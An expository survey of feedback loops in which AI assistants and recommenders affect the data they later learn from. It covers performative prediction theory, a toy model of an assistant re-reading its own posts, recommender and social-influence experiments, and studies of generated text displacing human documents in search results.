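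*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extends the theory by replacing the distribution map with a transition map, in which the next distribution depends on both the model and the current distribution. In a version of one of the paper's examples, the next mean is 1 plus 0.6 times the current mean plus 0.6 times θ, the model's prediction. If the mean starts at 1 and the model always predicts 1, the mean still rises to 2.2, then 2.92, then 3.35, and tends to 4, even though the model never changes.

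Brown and colleagues proved that, for any fixed model, the data distribution settles if the transition map has a sensitivity below 1, meaning that a change in the current distribution or in θ causes a smaller change in the next distribution. The final distribution then depends only on the model, not on the starting distribution.

Retraining is riskier in such a world. If the company sets θ to the current mean in every round of the example, each new mean is 1 plus 1.2 times the last, so the mean grows without limit. Without the memory, the new mean would be 1 + 0.6θ and would settle at 2.5. The memory lowers the highest safe sensitivity in this example from 1 to 0.5, because the old data and the model push the mean in the same direction.

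Another of their transition maps replaces only part of the data in each round. If a fifth of the text an assistant can find were replaced every day, about 11% of today's text would remain after ten days, even if the company fixed the assistant today. The case of Grok's surname shows the same delay, since people's jokes about its posts remained after the posts were gone.

Brown and colleagues concede that there is no clear way to check in practice whether a fixed transition map exists or how sensitive it is. They recommend reading their theorems as conditional statements: if the world doesn't react too strongly, simple retraining is sensible.

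### Results from 2026

Recent work has made the theory more realistic and, for the training loop, more reassuring. A model is rarely the only thing that changes its data, so Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, assume that a share α of the data comes from outside and doesn't react to the model. This multiplies the strength of the feedback by 1 − α. The example that grew without limit, with a sensitivity of 1.5, would settle if half the data came from outside, because 1.5 × 0.5 is 0.75, which is below 1.

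The outside data help less if they keep changing, because the stable point then moves and the retrained model always lags behind it. In Lee and Zrnic's simulations of credit scoring, a larger share of outside data improved retraining when the outside population stayed the same and made it worse when that population changed at random. Posts about a settled historical question resemble the first case, and posts during breaking news resemble the second.

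Strong feedback remains difficult to handle if the company requires a single stable model. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), Anagnostides and colleagues proved that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding such a model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that probably has no efficient solution method.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids this problem by letting the company choose at random among the models it has trained so far. The paper considers no-regret learning methods, whose long-run average loss is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. Choosing at random among the models such a method produces is stable on average, however people react to the predictions. A related result covers data that depend on the whole history of deployed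 models. Farina and Perdomo see this as a reason why common training methods don't lead to runaway loops.

Stability in this sense guarantees only that no other single model would have had a lower loss on the data that arose. It does not limit how far the models moved those data. Farina and Perdomo point to cases in which the stable solution has the highest possible performative risk. The guarantee also covers only a system that keeps learning from its losses, which an assistant does not do between posts.

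In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) studies models that strongly influence their own data. He assumes that outcomes always depend partly on something the model doesn't affect, such as the quality of a video on a platform that recommends videos. Under this assumption, retraining with a suitable penalty on large predictions converges however strong the feedback is. The predictions may have the wrong size, but they rank the videos correctly. In his illustration, clicks depend 90% on how the platform ranks an item and 10% on the item's quality, and retraining still leads the model to rank by quality.

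Hardt applies the same idea to language models that train on a mixture of fresh text and text from the previous model. In his idealised version, each round of training multiplies the model's distance from the fresh text by the share of the mixture that is generated. If that share is 90%, about 12% of the original distance remains after twenty rounds. The model converges more slowly if the company keeps all the old generated text, but it still converges as long as enough fresh text keeps arriving.

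This helps only as far as the fresh text is accurate. If 5% of people's posts on a subject repeat a false claim, the model will eventually repeat it 5% of the time. Hardt's model also reproduces its training mixture exactly, but an assistant that answers from search results might repeat a claim more often than the claim appears in them. In that case, fresh text may not be enough.

### A small model of the retrieval loop

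The simple arithmetic model below illustrates how much this matters. It uses invented numbers and does not estimate what Grok does.

Time passes in rounds, which could be days. Each round brings *a* posts by the assistant and *h* posts by other people on one subject. A fixed share *q* of the other people's posts carries a false claim. The assistant reads all the posts of the previous round, including its own, and a share *x* of these carries the claim. It then repeats the claim in a share *gx* of its new posts, or in all of them if *gx* is more than 1. If *g* is 1, the assistant repeats the claim as often as it reads it, and if *g* is 1.5, half as often again. The share in the next round is

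next x = (a × min(1, gx) + h × q) / (a + h)

Suppose that *q* is 0.05 and that *x* starts there too. The table gives the shares at which the loop settles.

| g | Assistant's posts for each outside post | All posts with the claim | Assistant's posts with the claim | Assistant's posts with the claim if it cannot read its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any number | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 10% | 15% | 7.5% |
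| 1.5 | 2 | about 68% | 100% | 7.5% |

With *g* at 1, the claim's share stays at 5% however much the assistant posts. If a burst of false posts raised the share for a day, it would drift back to 5%, though more slowly if the assistant posted more. This is Hardt's mixture of fresh and generated text, with the platform's posts in place of the training data.

With *g* at 1.5 and equal numbers of posts, the share rises from 5% to 6.25%, then to 7.2%, and levels off at 10%. If the assistant posts twice as much as everyone else combined, the share rises by 1.67 percentage points every round until, after 37 rounds, two thirds of all posts carry the claim. The assistant then repeats it in every post, and the share stops at about 68% only because most of the other people's posts still don't carry it.

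The two cases differ so much because of the product of *g* and the assistant's share of what it reads, *a*/(*a* + *h*). This product corresponds to εβ/γ in the theorem on retraining, and other people's share of the posts corresponds to Lee and Zrnic's α. The product is 0.75 when the assistant and other people write equal numbers of posts, so each rise is smaller than the one before, and it is exactly 1 when the assistant writes twice as many. At 1 or above, the claim spreads until every post by the assistant carries it. A product somewhat below 1 can have the same effect, because other people's posts keep adding the claim. With *q* at 0.05, this happens when the assistant writes about 65% of what it reads if *g* is 1.5, or about 30% if *g* is 3.

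The loops also respond differently if people stop making the claim (*q* falls to zero) after the shares have settled. With equal numbers of posts from people and the assistant, the claim's share falls from 10% to about 0.6% within ten rounds. With twice as many posts from the assistant as from people, the claim stays in two thirds of all posts indefinitely.

If the operator removes the assistant's own posts from what it reads, the assistant sees the claim in 5% of posts and repeats it in 1.5 × 5% = 7.5% of its own. This holds in both cases with *g* at 1.5, because how much the assistant posts no longer matters. The drop from 15% or 100% to 7.5% is the part of the excess caused by self-reinforcement. The remaining excess over 5% comes from how the assistant handles other people's posts, which the filter doesn't change.

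The filter also does not stop coordinated manipulation. In the case with equal numbers, if a group of accounts doubles *q* to 10%, the assistant's share of posts with the claim doubles from 15% to 30% without the filter and from 7.5% to 15% with it.

### What the small model leaves out

The least realistic assumption is that other people ignore the assistant. Suppose instead that people copy it, adding two percentage points to *q* for every ten percentage points of the assistant's posts that carry the claim. The filter then leaves the claim in 10.7% of the assistant's posts instead of 7.5%. If copying adds five points, the share is 30%, and if it adds about 6.2 or more, the claim spreads to all the assistant's posts. Indirect return can therefore restore the whole loop even when the filter catches every post from the assistant's account.

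A constant *g* is also unlikely. For example, an assistant might read five posts picked at random and side with the majority. If 5% of posts carry a false claim, it repeats the claim in about 0.1% of its answers. If 60% of posts carry the claim, it repeats it in 68% of its answers. Under this rule, rare falsehoods would die out and common ones would grow.

There can then be a tipping point. Suppose this assistant wrote nine tenths of the posts it could find, and 5% of the other posts always carried the claim. If the claim started in half of all posts, its share would shrink, but if it started in 60%, its share would grow to about 90%. A group of accounts could push the claim past the tipping point for a single round and then stop posting, and the assistant's own posts would continue to increase the claim's share.

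The model also treats all posts alike. A real search ranks them, so the effect depends on the assistant's share of the texts it receives for a particular question, which may be very different from its share of all posts on the platform. Grok writes a small fraction of all posts on X, but in a short thread it may have written half the text it receives, and in July 2025 nearly everything about its surname originated in its own posts. The model also leaves out rebuttals, which can expose the assistant to a claim more often, as in the Eastmere example, or make it less likely to repeat the claim, as an updated news article may have done for Bing.

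To replace the invented numbers with real ones, researchers would need to measure at least four things:

- *g*, by giving an assistant sets of search results in which a chosen share of the posts carries a claim, and counting how often it repeats the claim. Putting generated answers back into a search index is one way to test whether *g* is above 1.
- the assistant's share of the texts it receives, including paraphrases and screenshots of its posts. The operator's logs would show most of this.
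- how often people would post the claim if the assistant had never mentioned it. This is the hardest to find out on a platform where the assistant has been answering for months.
- how much people copy from the assistant, for instance by withholding some of its replies at random and comparing what people post afterwards.

An operator could also estimate the strength of the loop without separating these. Hardt shows that three successive models are enough to calculate the feedback in his version of retraining, and the same method works here. In the case with equal numbers of posts, the share of posts with the claim rises by 1.25 percentage points in the first round and by 0.94 in the second. Dividing the second rise by the first gives 0.75, the product of *g* and the assistant's share.

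The trick fails if the outside posts change between rounds, as Hardt warns of his own version. It would therefore be least reliable during breaking news. Random variation also causes errors, because a chance surplus of false posts in one round affects what the assistant writes in the next. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, studied how such errors carry over when a company repeatedly retrains a model. In their simulations, confidence intervals calculated without accounting for the carried-over errors could be far too narrow, even after many rounds.

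## Studies of feedback in recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products a website shows each user. People mostly click on what they see, and the company trains the next version of the system on those clicks, so the system's choices affect what it later learns. This loop is older than the one through a chatbot's public replies, and researchers know much more about it. They have simulated it, tested parts of it on thousands of volunteers, and changed the feeds of real users on X, Facebook and Reddit. The experiments with people are especially useful here because they measure how strongly people react to what a system or earlier users show them, which the theory of performative prediction has to assume.

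### Echo chambers and filter bubbles

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes echo chambers from filter bubbles, terms that many people use interchangeably. In an echo chamber, a user's interest in something grows or shrinks because they keep seeing it, while a filter bubble is the limited selection the system shows them. Someone who sees the same five topics every day is in a filter bubble even if their tastes never change.

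Jiang and colleagues represent a user's interest in an item as a number, positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. In their simulation, a user with an interest of 0 clicks on the item half the time, and a user with an interest of 1 clicks 73% of the time. Suppose each click raises the interest slightly and each ignored recommendation lowers it by the same amount. At 0, the increases and decreases cancel out on average. At 1, the user clicks more recommendations than they ignore, so the interest tends to rise, which makes further clicks more likely. At −1, the interest tends to fall.

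They call an interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began, and they prove two results about an item that the system keeps showing forever:

- The interest is weakly degenerate, meaning that it keeps reaching new extremes but may return in between, if there is a level above which it always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling.
- It is strongly degenerate, meaning that it moves away for good, if in addition each step has a limited size and, far from the middle, the average step points outwards by at least some fixed amount.

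We can infer little about real people from weak degeneracy, because a user whose interest nearly always returns to normal can still meet the condition, and the wait for an extreme could be longer than a lifetime. Strong degeneracy is more worrying, but it requires interests to keep reinforcing themselves however extreme they become.

The recommender affects how fast a user's interests drift. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who saw five items at a time from a pool of 100, over 5,000 steps. Interests drifted fastest under a recommender that had information about which items would change them most quickly. A recommender with perfect information about the user's current interests ranked second, followed by two that had to learn from clicks. All four soon narrowed their selection to about five items. Random recommendations caused the slowest drift.

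Adding randomness did not reliably slow the drift, however. A little noise in the recommender that had access to the user's interests sped the drift up, because the system found items that captured the user's interest more quickly than those it was already recommending. More noise slowed the drift down again.

A steady supply of new items worked better. With a fixed pool, a system that runs forever must show at least one item infinitely often. If the pool grows at least in proportion to time, the system can limit how often it shows each item, but only if it uses the new ones. In the simulation, the two perfectly informed recommenders kept repeating their top choices however fast the pool grew, while the drift largely stopped under random recommendations and under a system that always showed unseen items first.

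### Do users become more alike?

Jiang and colleagues considered one user at a time. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. They use "algorithmic confounding" to describe a basic problem with click data, which is that a company that trains on clicks alone cannot tell whether a click shows what a user likes or only what the system put at the top of the list.

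In each round of the simulation, ten new items arrived and every user chose one item. The simulation compared random recommendations, and ideal ones based on users' true tastes, with four common ways of recommending: by overall popularity, by an item's attributes, by friends' choices and by patterns in everyone's past behaviour. The researchers measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen.

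Systems trained only once made users slightly more alike than ideal recommendations did, and the difference then faded. When retrained after every round, all four systems made users more alike than the ideal system did, and the gap grew with each cycle without a matching gain in how much users liked their choices. Recommending by popularity had the largest effect across the whole community. The users who benefited least from the recommendations were generally those whose behaviour had moved closest to that of their most similar neighbour.

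The loop also distorts the usual test of a recommender, in which researchers hide some recorded clicks and check whether the system can predict them. If an earlier system influenced those clicks, the test favours systems that resemble it. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, a film site whose public data many researchers use. The site recommends films from patterns in its users' behaviour, so methods of that type will probably score well on its data. They advise companies to record at least what the system was showing at each click. In a preliminary test, giving the recorded choices different weights in training made users better off and less alike.

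A later study, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), based its simulation on real purchase records and got less uniform results. It started with about a million Amazon purchases by 2,191 people in 1,561 product categories. After six months of real data, it simulated customers' purchases for two years, retraining the recommender every month. It tested seven recommenders and varied how often customers followed the recommendations, from never to always.

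The more often customers followed the recommendations, the more evenly each customer's purchases were spread across categories. But under most recommenders, the shop's total sales became concentrated in fewer categories. Both can happen if the system leads everyone to add the same categories. For example, if hundreds of customers who used to buy mostly dog food start buying vitamins too, each one buys a wider range of products, but vitamins make up a larger share of the shop's sales.

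Whether customers became more alike depended on the recommender. When they always followed the recommendations, the average similarity between customers rose by 110% under LightGCN, a recommender that suggested only the 20 most popular categories, and fell by 33% under another, NeuMF. NeuMF was still the best at predicting purchases, and it left sales about as concentrated as they would have been without recommendations.

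Retraining on confounded data therefore doesn't always make people more alike, although the two simulations are hard to compare directly. Chaney and colleagues compared users with those of an ideal system, while Barlacchi and colleagues compared them with customers of a shop where nobody followed recommendations. Both teams had to invent a rule for how people choose, and Barlacchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing this rule significantly changed the predicted diversity.

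### The Music Lab

Experiments with people avoid this problem. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world, so the eight worlds were repeated runs from the same starting point.

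In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who saw no download counts. Success also became harder to predict, because the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

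Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid. This may be because the order made other people's preferences more obvious, and because people tend to try whatever is at the top of a list, regardless of why it is there. A search engine that ranks posts by likes would favor popular posts in the same two ways.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, tested the effect of false popularity. The researchers inverted the true ranking, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the ranking as a whole did not stay inverted, partly because the very best songs recovered.

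*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can work. Many people choose the most popular option, but a substantial number resist and choose what they think is best. Their choices give others a reason to do the same, and the better option can rise from a small minority to the lead. This requires that people can judge quality for themselves. They can judge a song by listening to it, but readers of a claim about a bridge inspection mostly can't check it.

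### A single planted vote

In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor spent five months randomly giving each of 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit one fake upvote, one fake downvote or no vote. Users viewed the comments more than 10 million times and rated them over 308,000 times, according to Live Science's *Why Positive Online Ratings Hold Surprising Sway*.

MIT News reported that the next person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it too. If 50 in 1,000 people would normally have upvoted the comment, about 66 would after the fake vote. These comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average. Planted downvotes had no lasting effect because, although some users added more downvotes, a larger number responded with upvotes that offset them.

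The effect appeared in the politics, business, and culture and society categories, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun". Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, suggested that the difference between upvotes and downvotes might partly reflect a friendly atmosphere on this site. In a blog post, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) wrote that the fake votes drew more people to vote, but he and his colleagues found little evidence that they drew a different type of person. At least part of the effect was therefore a change of opinion.

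On many sites, an early vote also brings a post more readers. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) explains that these sites rank well-rated posts higher, so more people see them and can rate them.

People are probably harder to influence when they have other information. *Culling the herd* (2016), a randomised experiment on a video-on-demand service, tentatively suggests that herding affects ratings less when customers can learn about a product's quality elsewhere. Grok's surname was the opposite case, since no accurate source existed.

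### Experiments on live feeds

In many simulations, feed algorithms push people towards extremes or divide them into hostile groups. Most field experiments have found little or no effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. In related experiments, they removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization.

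Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, some had to switch feeds and others stayed on their usual one.

Switching the algorithm on made users' opinions on policy and current events more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, 40.9% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed held a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33.4% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed users' party identification or affective polarization, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other.

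Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The algorithm led users to follow conservative political activists, and users kept following them after it was switched off, so these accounts' posts still appeared in their chronological feeds. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can therefore miss an effect the algorithm has already had. An experiment that withheld Grok's replies from people who had been reading them for a year could miss earlier effects in the same way.

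A weakness of the comparison is that only about 1,200 participants began with the chronological feed. X's default was the algorithmic feed, so most of these participants had presumably chosen to avoid it and may therefore have reacted differently from other users.

Reordering the feed had small effects in a longer experiment. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on X, Facebook and Reddit around the 2024 election. They tested five alternative rankings, including ones that promoted constructive posts or added news from reliable sources. Taken together, the rankings reduced affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations over six months. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Time spent rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X and fell on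 Facebook and Reddit. The rankings had no significant effect on news knowledge or support for political violence.

Stray and colleagues compare this with an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues (2025), who moved polarizing posts down in people's X feeds for ten days and reduced the gap by 2.1 points. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports that moving such posts up had the opposite effect. The order of a feed can evidently change how people feel about their opponents, but by only a point or two in these experiments.

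### Why the field effects are smaller

Part of the difference comes from what researchers measure. Clicks and purchases respond directly to a list of recommendations, whereas political attitudes also depend on family, work, television and much else. For purchases, field results can be closer to the simulations. Barlacchi and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2018) on an online retail platform, where recommendations made individual purchases more diverse but total purchases less diverse. Barlacchi and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulation, but they also cite field studies in which recommendations narrowed what individuals consumed.

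Simulations also depend on assumptions about people that may be wrong. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) predicts that showing people opposing views can help or harm, depending on how many react by moving further from those views. The paper calibrates none of its parameters to data and acknowledges that controlled experiments have found little evidence of such reactions.

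Field experiments leave out most of the feedback loop. They change the feeds of a few thousand people, while millions of others continue to write, like and share posts under the old algorithm. The supply of posts and the data used to train the platform's next model therefore hardly change. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure these indirect effects. They expect that polarization would fall more if a platform changed everyone's feed, because less polarized users would share fewer polarizing posts and popular accounts would adapt.

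Small effects can build up in a loop. If a change in the feed moves opinion by one point each round, and 75% of any existing shift carries over to the next round through what people post, the total shift approaches four points. If only 10% carries over, the total approaches about 1.1 points. An experiment on a few thousand users roughly measures the one-point effect of a single round but provides little evidence of how much carries over.

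### From selecting posts to writing them

An early advantage probably matters for an assistant too. Grok often replies within minutes, before most people have seen the post, so its answer can collect likes and copies while there are no better answers. Later searches may then favour it, especially if they filter by likes. The Music Lab results suggest that when several answers seem plausible, chance and timing could affect which one spreads. The advantage should be greatest in the first hours of a news event, when readers have few other sources.

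Posts on X are also confounded in Chaney and colleagues' sense, since some users who agree with Grok are only repeating it. A log of who had seen which reply would help separate them from the rest.

Jiang and colleagues' remedy, which is to keep adding to the pool of items to recommend, is less promising on a platform because new posts may repeat old information. By Tuesday, the search about the Eastmere bridge returned forty recent posts, all based on the same mistake.

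Uniformity is also a poor measure of harm for questions of fact. If everyone in a music market downloads the same song, some people are probably missing songs they would have liked more, but nobody loses anything if everyone in Eastmere comes to believe the truth about the bridge. Studies of an assistant therefore need to check its claims against the facts as well as measure how far people agree.

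The largest difference is that a recommender selects existing items, while an assistant writes new ones. A recommender can show a false post to a million people, but it cannot produce another post with the same claim. Grok's first reply about the bridge introduced a claim that nobody on X had made.

Grok also posts under a name that some people trust and others distrust. The fake upvotes on the news site were anonymous and gave no reasons, so their effect is not a good estimate of how people respond to a written answer they asked for. A wrong reply is also harder to correct than an unfair vote. Users of the news site could cancel an unfair downvote with one click, but to correct Grok's reply about the bridge, someone has to find the inspection records, write a post and hope that the people who saw the reply will see the correction.

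## Experiments that put generated answers back into the search index

Researchers who lack Grok's logs can build a small version of the retrieval loop. They take a collection of documents and a list of questions, have a language model answer from the documents a search returns, add the answers to the collection, and ask the questions again. They can then see which documents the answers push out of the search results and how long mistakes last.

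### Correct documents drop out of the results

In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind, using models that are now several generations old, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They started with a collection of human-written text and 200 factual questions from each of four public test sets. Five language models first answered every question without a search, and the researchers added these answers to the collection. In each later round, every model received the top five search results for each question and wrote a new answer, which also went into the collection. Each question therefore gained five generated documents per round, for ten rounds. The researchers deleted giveaway phrases such as "As an AI language model" from the answers.

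The researchers compared ten search methods. Some ranked documents by the words they share with the question. Others used neural retrievers, which turn the question and each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and rank documents by how closely their embeddings match the question's.

At first, the generated text mostly improved the search results. On the TriviaQA test set, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five results rose from 62.5% to 82% under keyword ranking, because the models often gave the correct answer and stated it plainly. But between the first and tenth rounds, this share fell by about a fifth on two of the four test sets, averaged over the search methods. By the tenth round, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results on all four.

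The figure for the top 50 is less dramatic than it looks because, after ten rounds, the collection held 50 generated documents for each question, exactly enough to fill the list. Few questions have 50 human-written documents that address them directly, so even an unbiased search might have pushed most human text out. The top five results in the first round show more clearly how search methods differ. The collection then held only five generated documents per question, which took 81% to 86% of the top five places under a neural retriever called BGE, but 20% to 58% under keyword ranking.

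Answer accuracy hardly changed over the ten rounds. Correct documents disappeared mainly from the results for questions that the models were already getting wrong, so their loss caused few new errors. By the tenth round, the top five results contained the right answer for almost every question the model got right and almost none that it got wrong. Switches between right and wrong answers surged between the first and second rounds, then fell sharply and settled at fewer than 1% of questions per round.

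Flat accuracy therefore does not show a change that matters to users. Someone whose question was answered wrongly could at first have found a correct document among the results, but later would have found only documents that agreed with the wrong answer. The assistant that sides with the majority in the small model of the retrieval loop behaves similarly.

The persistent errors are only weak evidence of self-reinforcement, since a model that was wrong in the second round might have stayed wrong without any feedback. The drop in the ranking of correct documents is better evidence that the loop did harm, because the original documents were still in the collection and only the generated ones had pushed them down.

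This still happened when Chen and colleagues brought in stronger models as the rounds went on, in a separate test with keyword ranking on two of the test sets.

| | Natural Questions, round 1 | Natural Questions, round 10 | WebQ, round 1 | WebQ, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 29.5% | 33.7% | 35.5% | 44.2% |
| Questions with a correct document in the top 20 | 68.5% | 47.5% | 66.0% | 58.5% |
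| Human text in the top 5 | 77.7% | 5.8% | 87.0% | 19.2% |

Keyword ranking gave generated text the fewest places in the results at the start, but it also ended up returning mostly generated text. This is relevant to Grok because the example search xAI published used keywords.

### Answers that stop varying

*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, August 2026) reported a much larger experiment with newer models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Druck and Smith, who work at the search-marketing firm Graphite Growth, chose questions with no single right answer. Most were comparison questions, such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?", and the rest were requests for advice, for instance on personal branding.

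Each simulation began with web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for the question. In every round, a model answered the question ten times from a set of reference documents. The researchers then had the model expand one of its answers into an online article, and either replaced one of the original pages with the article or added it to a pool the model could search. In a third version, they replaced all the references at once with articles based on the ten answers.

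A question counted as collapsed when all ten answers named the same items or, for advice, when all the pairs of answers checked were paraphrases of each other. Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended in collapse. The largest set of simulations used search, which made it the closest to a real assistant. In that set, the share of comparison questions that had collapsed rose from 7% in the first round to 74% at the end. Collapse did not occur in control runs without the model's own articles.

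In the Twitch example, one streamer appeared in two of the first ten answers and another in five. Five rounds later, every streamer appeared either in all ten answers or in none. When the researchers ran this question nine times from the same starting point, different streamers remained each time. Chance had a similar effect on songs in the Music Lab, although this experiment had no audience. Even among the items that all ten answers mentioned at first, about 7% to 10% had dropped out by the end.

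When the researchers replaced only one of the five to ten pages, 23% of comparison questions collapsed, compared with 29% when they replaced every page. The models relied heavily on the one replacement article. They cited their own articles 38.9% of the time, AI-written pages from the original set 9.4% of the time and human-written pages 7.4% of the time.

Quality explains part of this gap, since GPT-5.2 rated the models' own articles as more direct, more relevant and better organised. But among documents with top marks on all three, the models still cited their own nearly three times as often as the others (38.2% against 13.3%). After adjusting for eight quality ratings, the citation rate was 26 percentage points higher for documents the model had written itself, and AI authorship alone made no difference.

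The cause remains unclear. A model may favour an article because it is written in the model's own style, or because it contains the answer the model would have given anyway. Druck and Smith suggest adding an article that gives a different answer, and checking whether one model over-cites articles by another. The ratings are also coarse, so two documents can both score five out of five for directness even though one is an expanded answer to the exact question and the other is a good general article.

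The experiment also provides some evidence about *g*, which in the small model measures how strongly an assistant repeats what it reads. For questions with ten references, Druck and Smith compared how many references mentioned an item with how many answers did. Items generally appeared in more answers than references, so *g* was above 1 for these questions, though the number of answers levelled off once about five references mentioned an item. But an assistant that compiles a list from several sources will naturally include items that only some of them mention. The result may not apply to questions with one correct answer, such as whether a bridge failed an inspection, which Druck and Smith left out. They measured how much the answers varied, and did not test whether the answers became less accurate.

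Both experiments left out new human text, which every real platform has. Chen and colleagues added only generated answers, and Druck and Smith chose not to simulate other people's publishing because it would have required too many extra assumptions. In the small model's terms, *h* was zero, so the loop ran at its strongest setting. The experiments show that human documents already in a collection do not reliably stop the loop, but they do not show how many new ones would be needed to stop it. Neither experiment included readers who could post corrections.

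### Adding AI text without a loop

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, measured one step more closely: how much of the AI text in a pool ends up in the search results. They took 1,000 queries from MS MARCO, a widely used set of search queries, and collected ten web pages for each through Google. They then added synthetic documents one at a time, up to 20 per query, and looked at the top ten results.

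In the first arm of the experiment, the small model GPT-5-nano merged randomly chosen original pages into new articles. Its instructions were to write like a search engine optimisation specialist and to include distinctive keywords from the originals. The table gives the AI-written share at each stage. Exposure contamination is the AI-written share of the retrieved documents.

| AI share of the pool | Exposure contamination, keyword ranking | Exposure contamination, language-model ranking | AI share of cited documents, keyword ranking | AI share of cited documents, language-model ranking |
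|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 56% | 53% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 77% | 79% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 87% | 82% |

The accuracy of the final answers stayed between 67% and 71% throughout. Yu and colleagues call this state "deceptively healthy", because someone who monitored only accuracy would not notice that most of the evidence was now synthetic.

In the second arm, the model wrote clickbait articles from scratch and replaced facts in them with plausible but incorrect ones. Under keyword ranking, these articles made up 24% of the results when they were half the pool and 19% when they were two thirds of it. When a language model ranked the documents, their share stayed below 0.1%. The answering model almost never cited the articles, even when the keyword search returned them. Accuracy under keyword ranking still fell from 68% to 66%.

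Yu and colleagues regard the 19% to 24% as a serious weakness of keyword ranking, but the false articles reached the results far less often than their share of the pool would suggest. It is also unclear why the language model ranked them so low. They were less accurate than the merged articles, but they also contained no material from the original pages and were written as clickbait. A false but sober article based on real pages might have ranked much higher. The mistaken reply about the Eastmere bridge, for example, was polite, to the point and partly based on a real council report.

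The experiment tests contamination rather than a full loop. The synthetic documents were written from the original pages or from scratch, and the system's answers never went back into the pool. Errors in its answers therefore could not affect later answers, so the stable accuracy is not evidence that a real loop would be harmless.

### Source bias

Generated text made up a larger share of the results than of the index in the first arm and in Chen and colleagues' loop. One possible reason is source bias, the tendency of some retrieval systems to rank AI-written text above human text with the same meaning. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They had a language model rewrite human passages without changing their meaning, put both versions in one collection, and checked which version neural retrievers ranked higher.

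In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) repeated the test with the same passages and confirmed the result for four retrievers. For questions about scientific claims, for instance, one retriever ranked the AI version of the right passage first 31.7% of the time and the human version first 20% of the time.

Researchers have proposed at least three explanations for why retrievers favor generated text, and two of them suggest that the bias is inherent in the technology. In a 2024 workshop paper, Dai and colleagues argue that generated text has a more focused meaning and less noise, so retrievers can match it to a question more easily. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Perplexity Trap* that retrievers built on language models overrate text with low perplexity, which means text that is easy for a language model to predict. Generated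 text tends to have low perplexity.

Two papers from 2026 attribute retrievers' preference for AI text to their training. Developers usually train a retriever on questions for which people have marked the relevant passages, and MS MARCO is the standard source. All four retrievers in the original test had been trained this way. When Xion and Nejdl tested retrievers that had not, some favoured AI text, some favoured human text, and some switched from one dataset to the other. A retriever called Contriever preferred human text on both datasets before training on MS MARCO and AI text on both afterwards. After this training, retrievers favoured AI text in seven of eight combinations of retriever and dataset.

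*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale, with 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text on every dataset, though some of the differences were not statistically significant. The other eight gave mixed results. Length did not explain the preference, which persisted when the researchers made the AI passages longer than the human ones.

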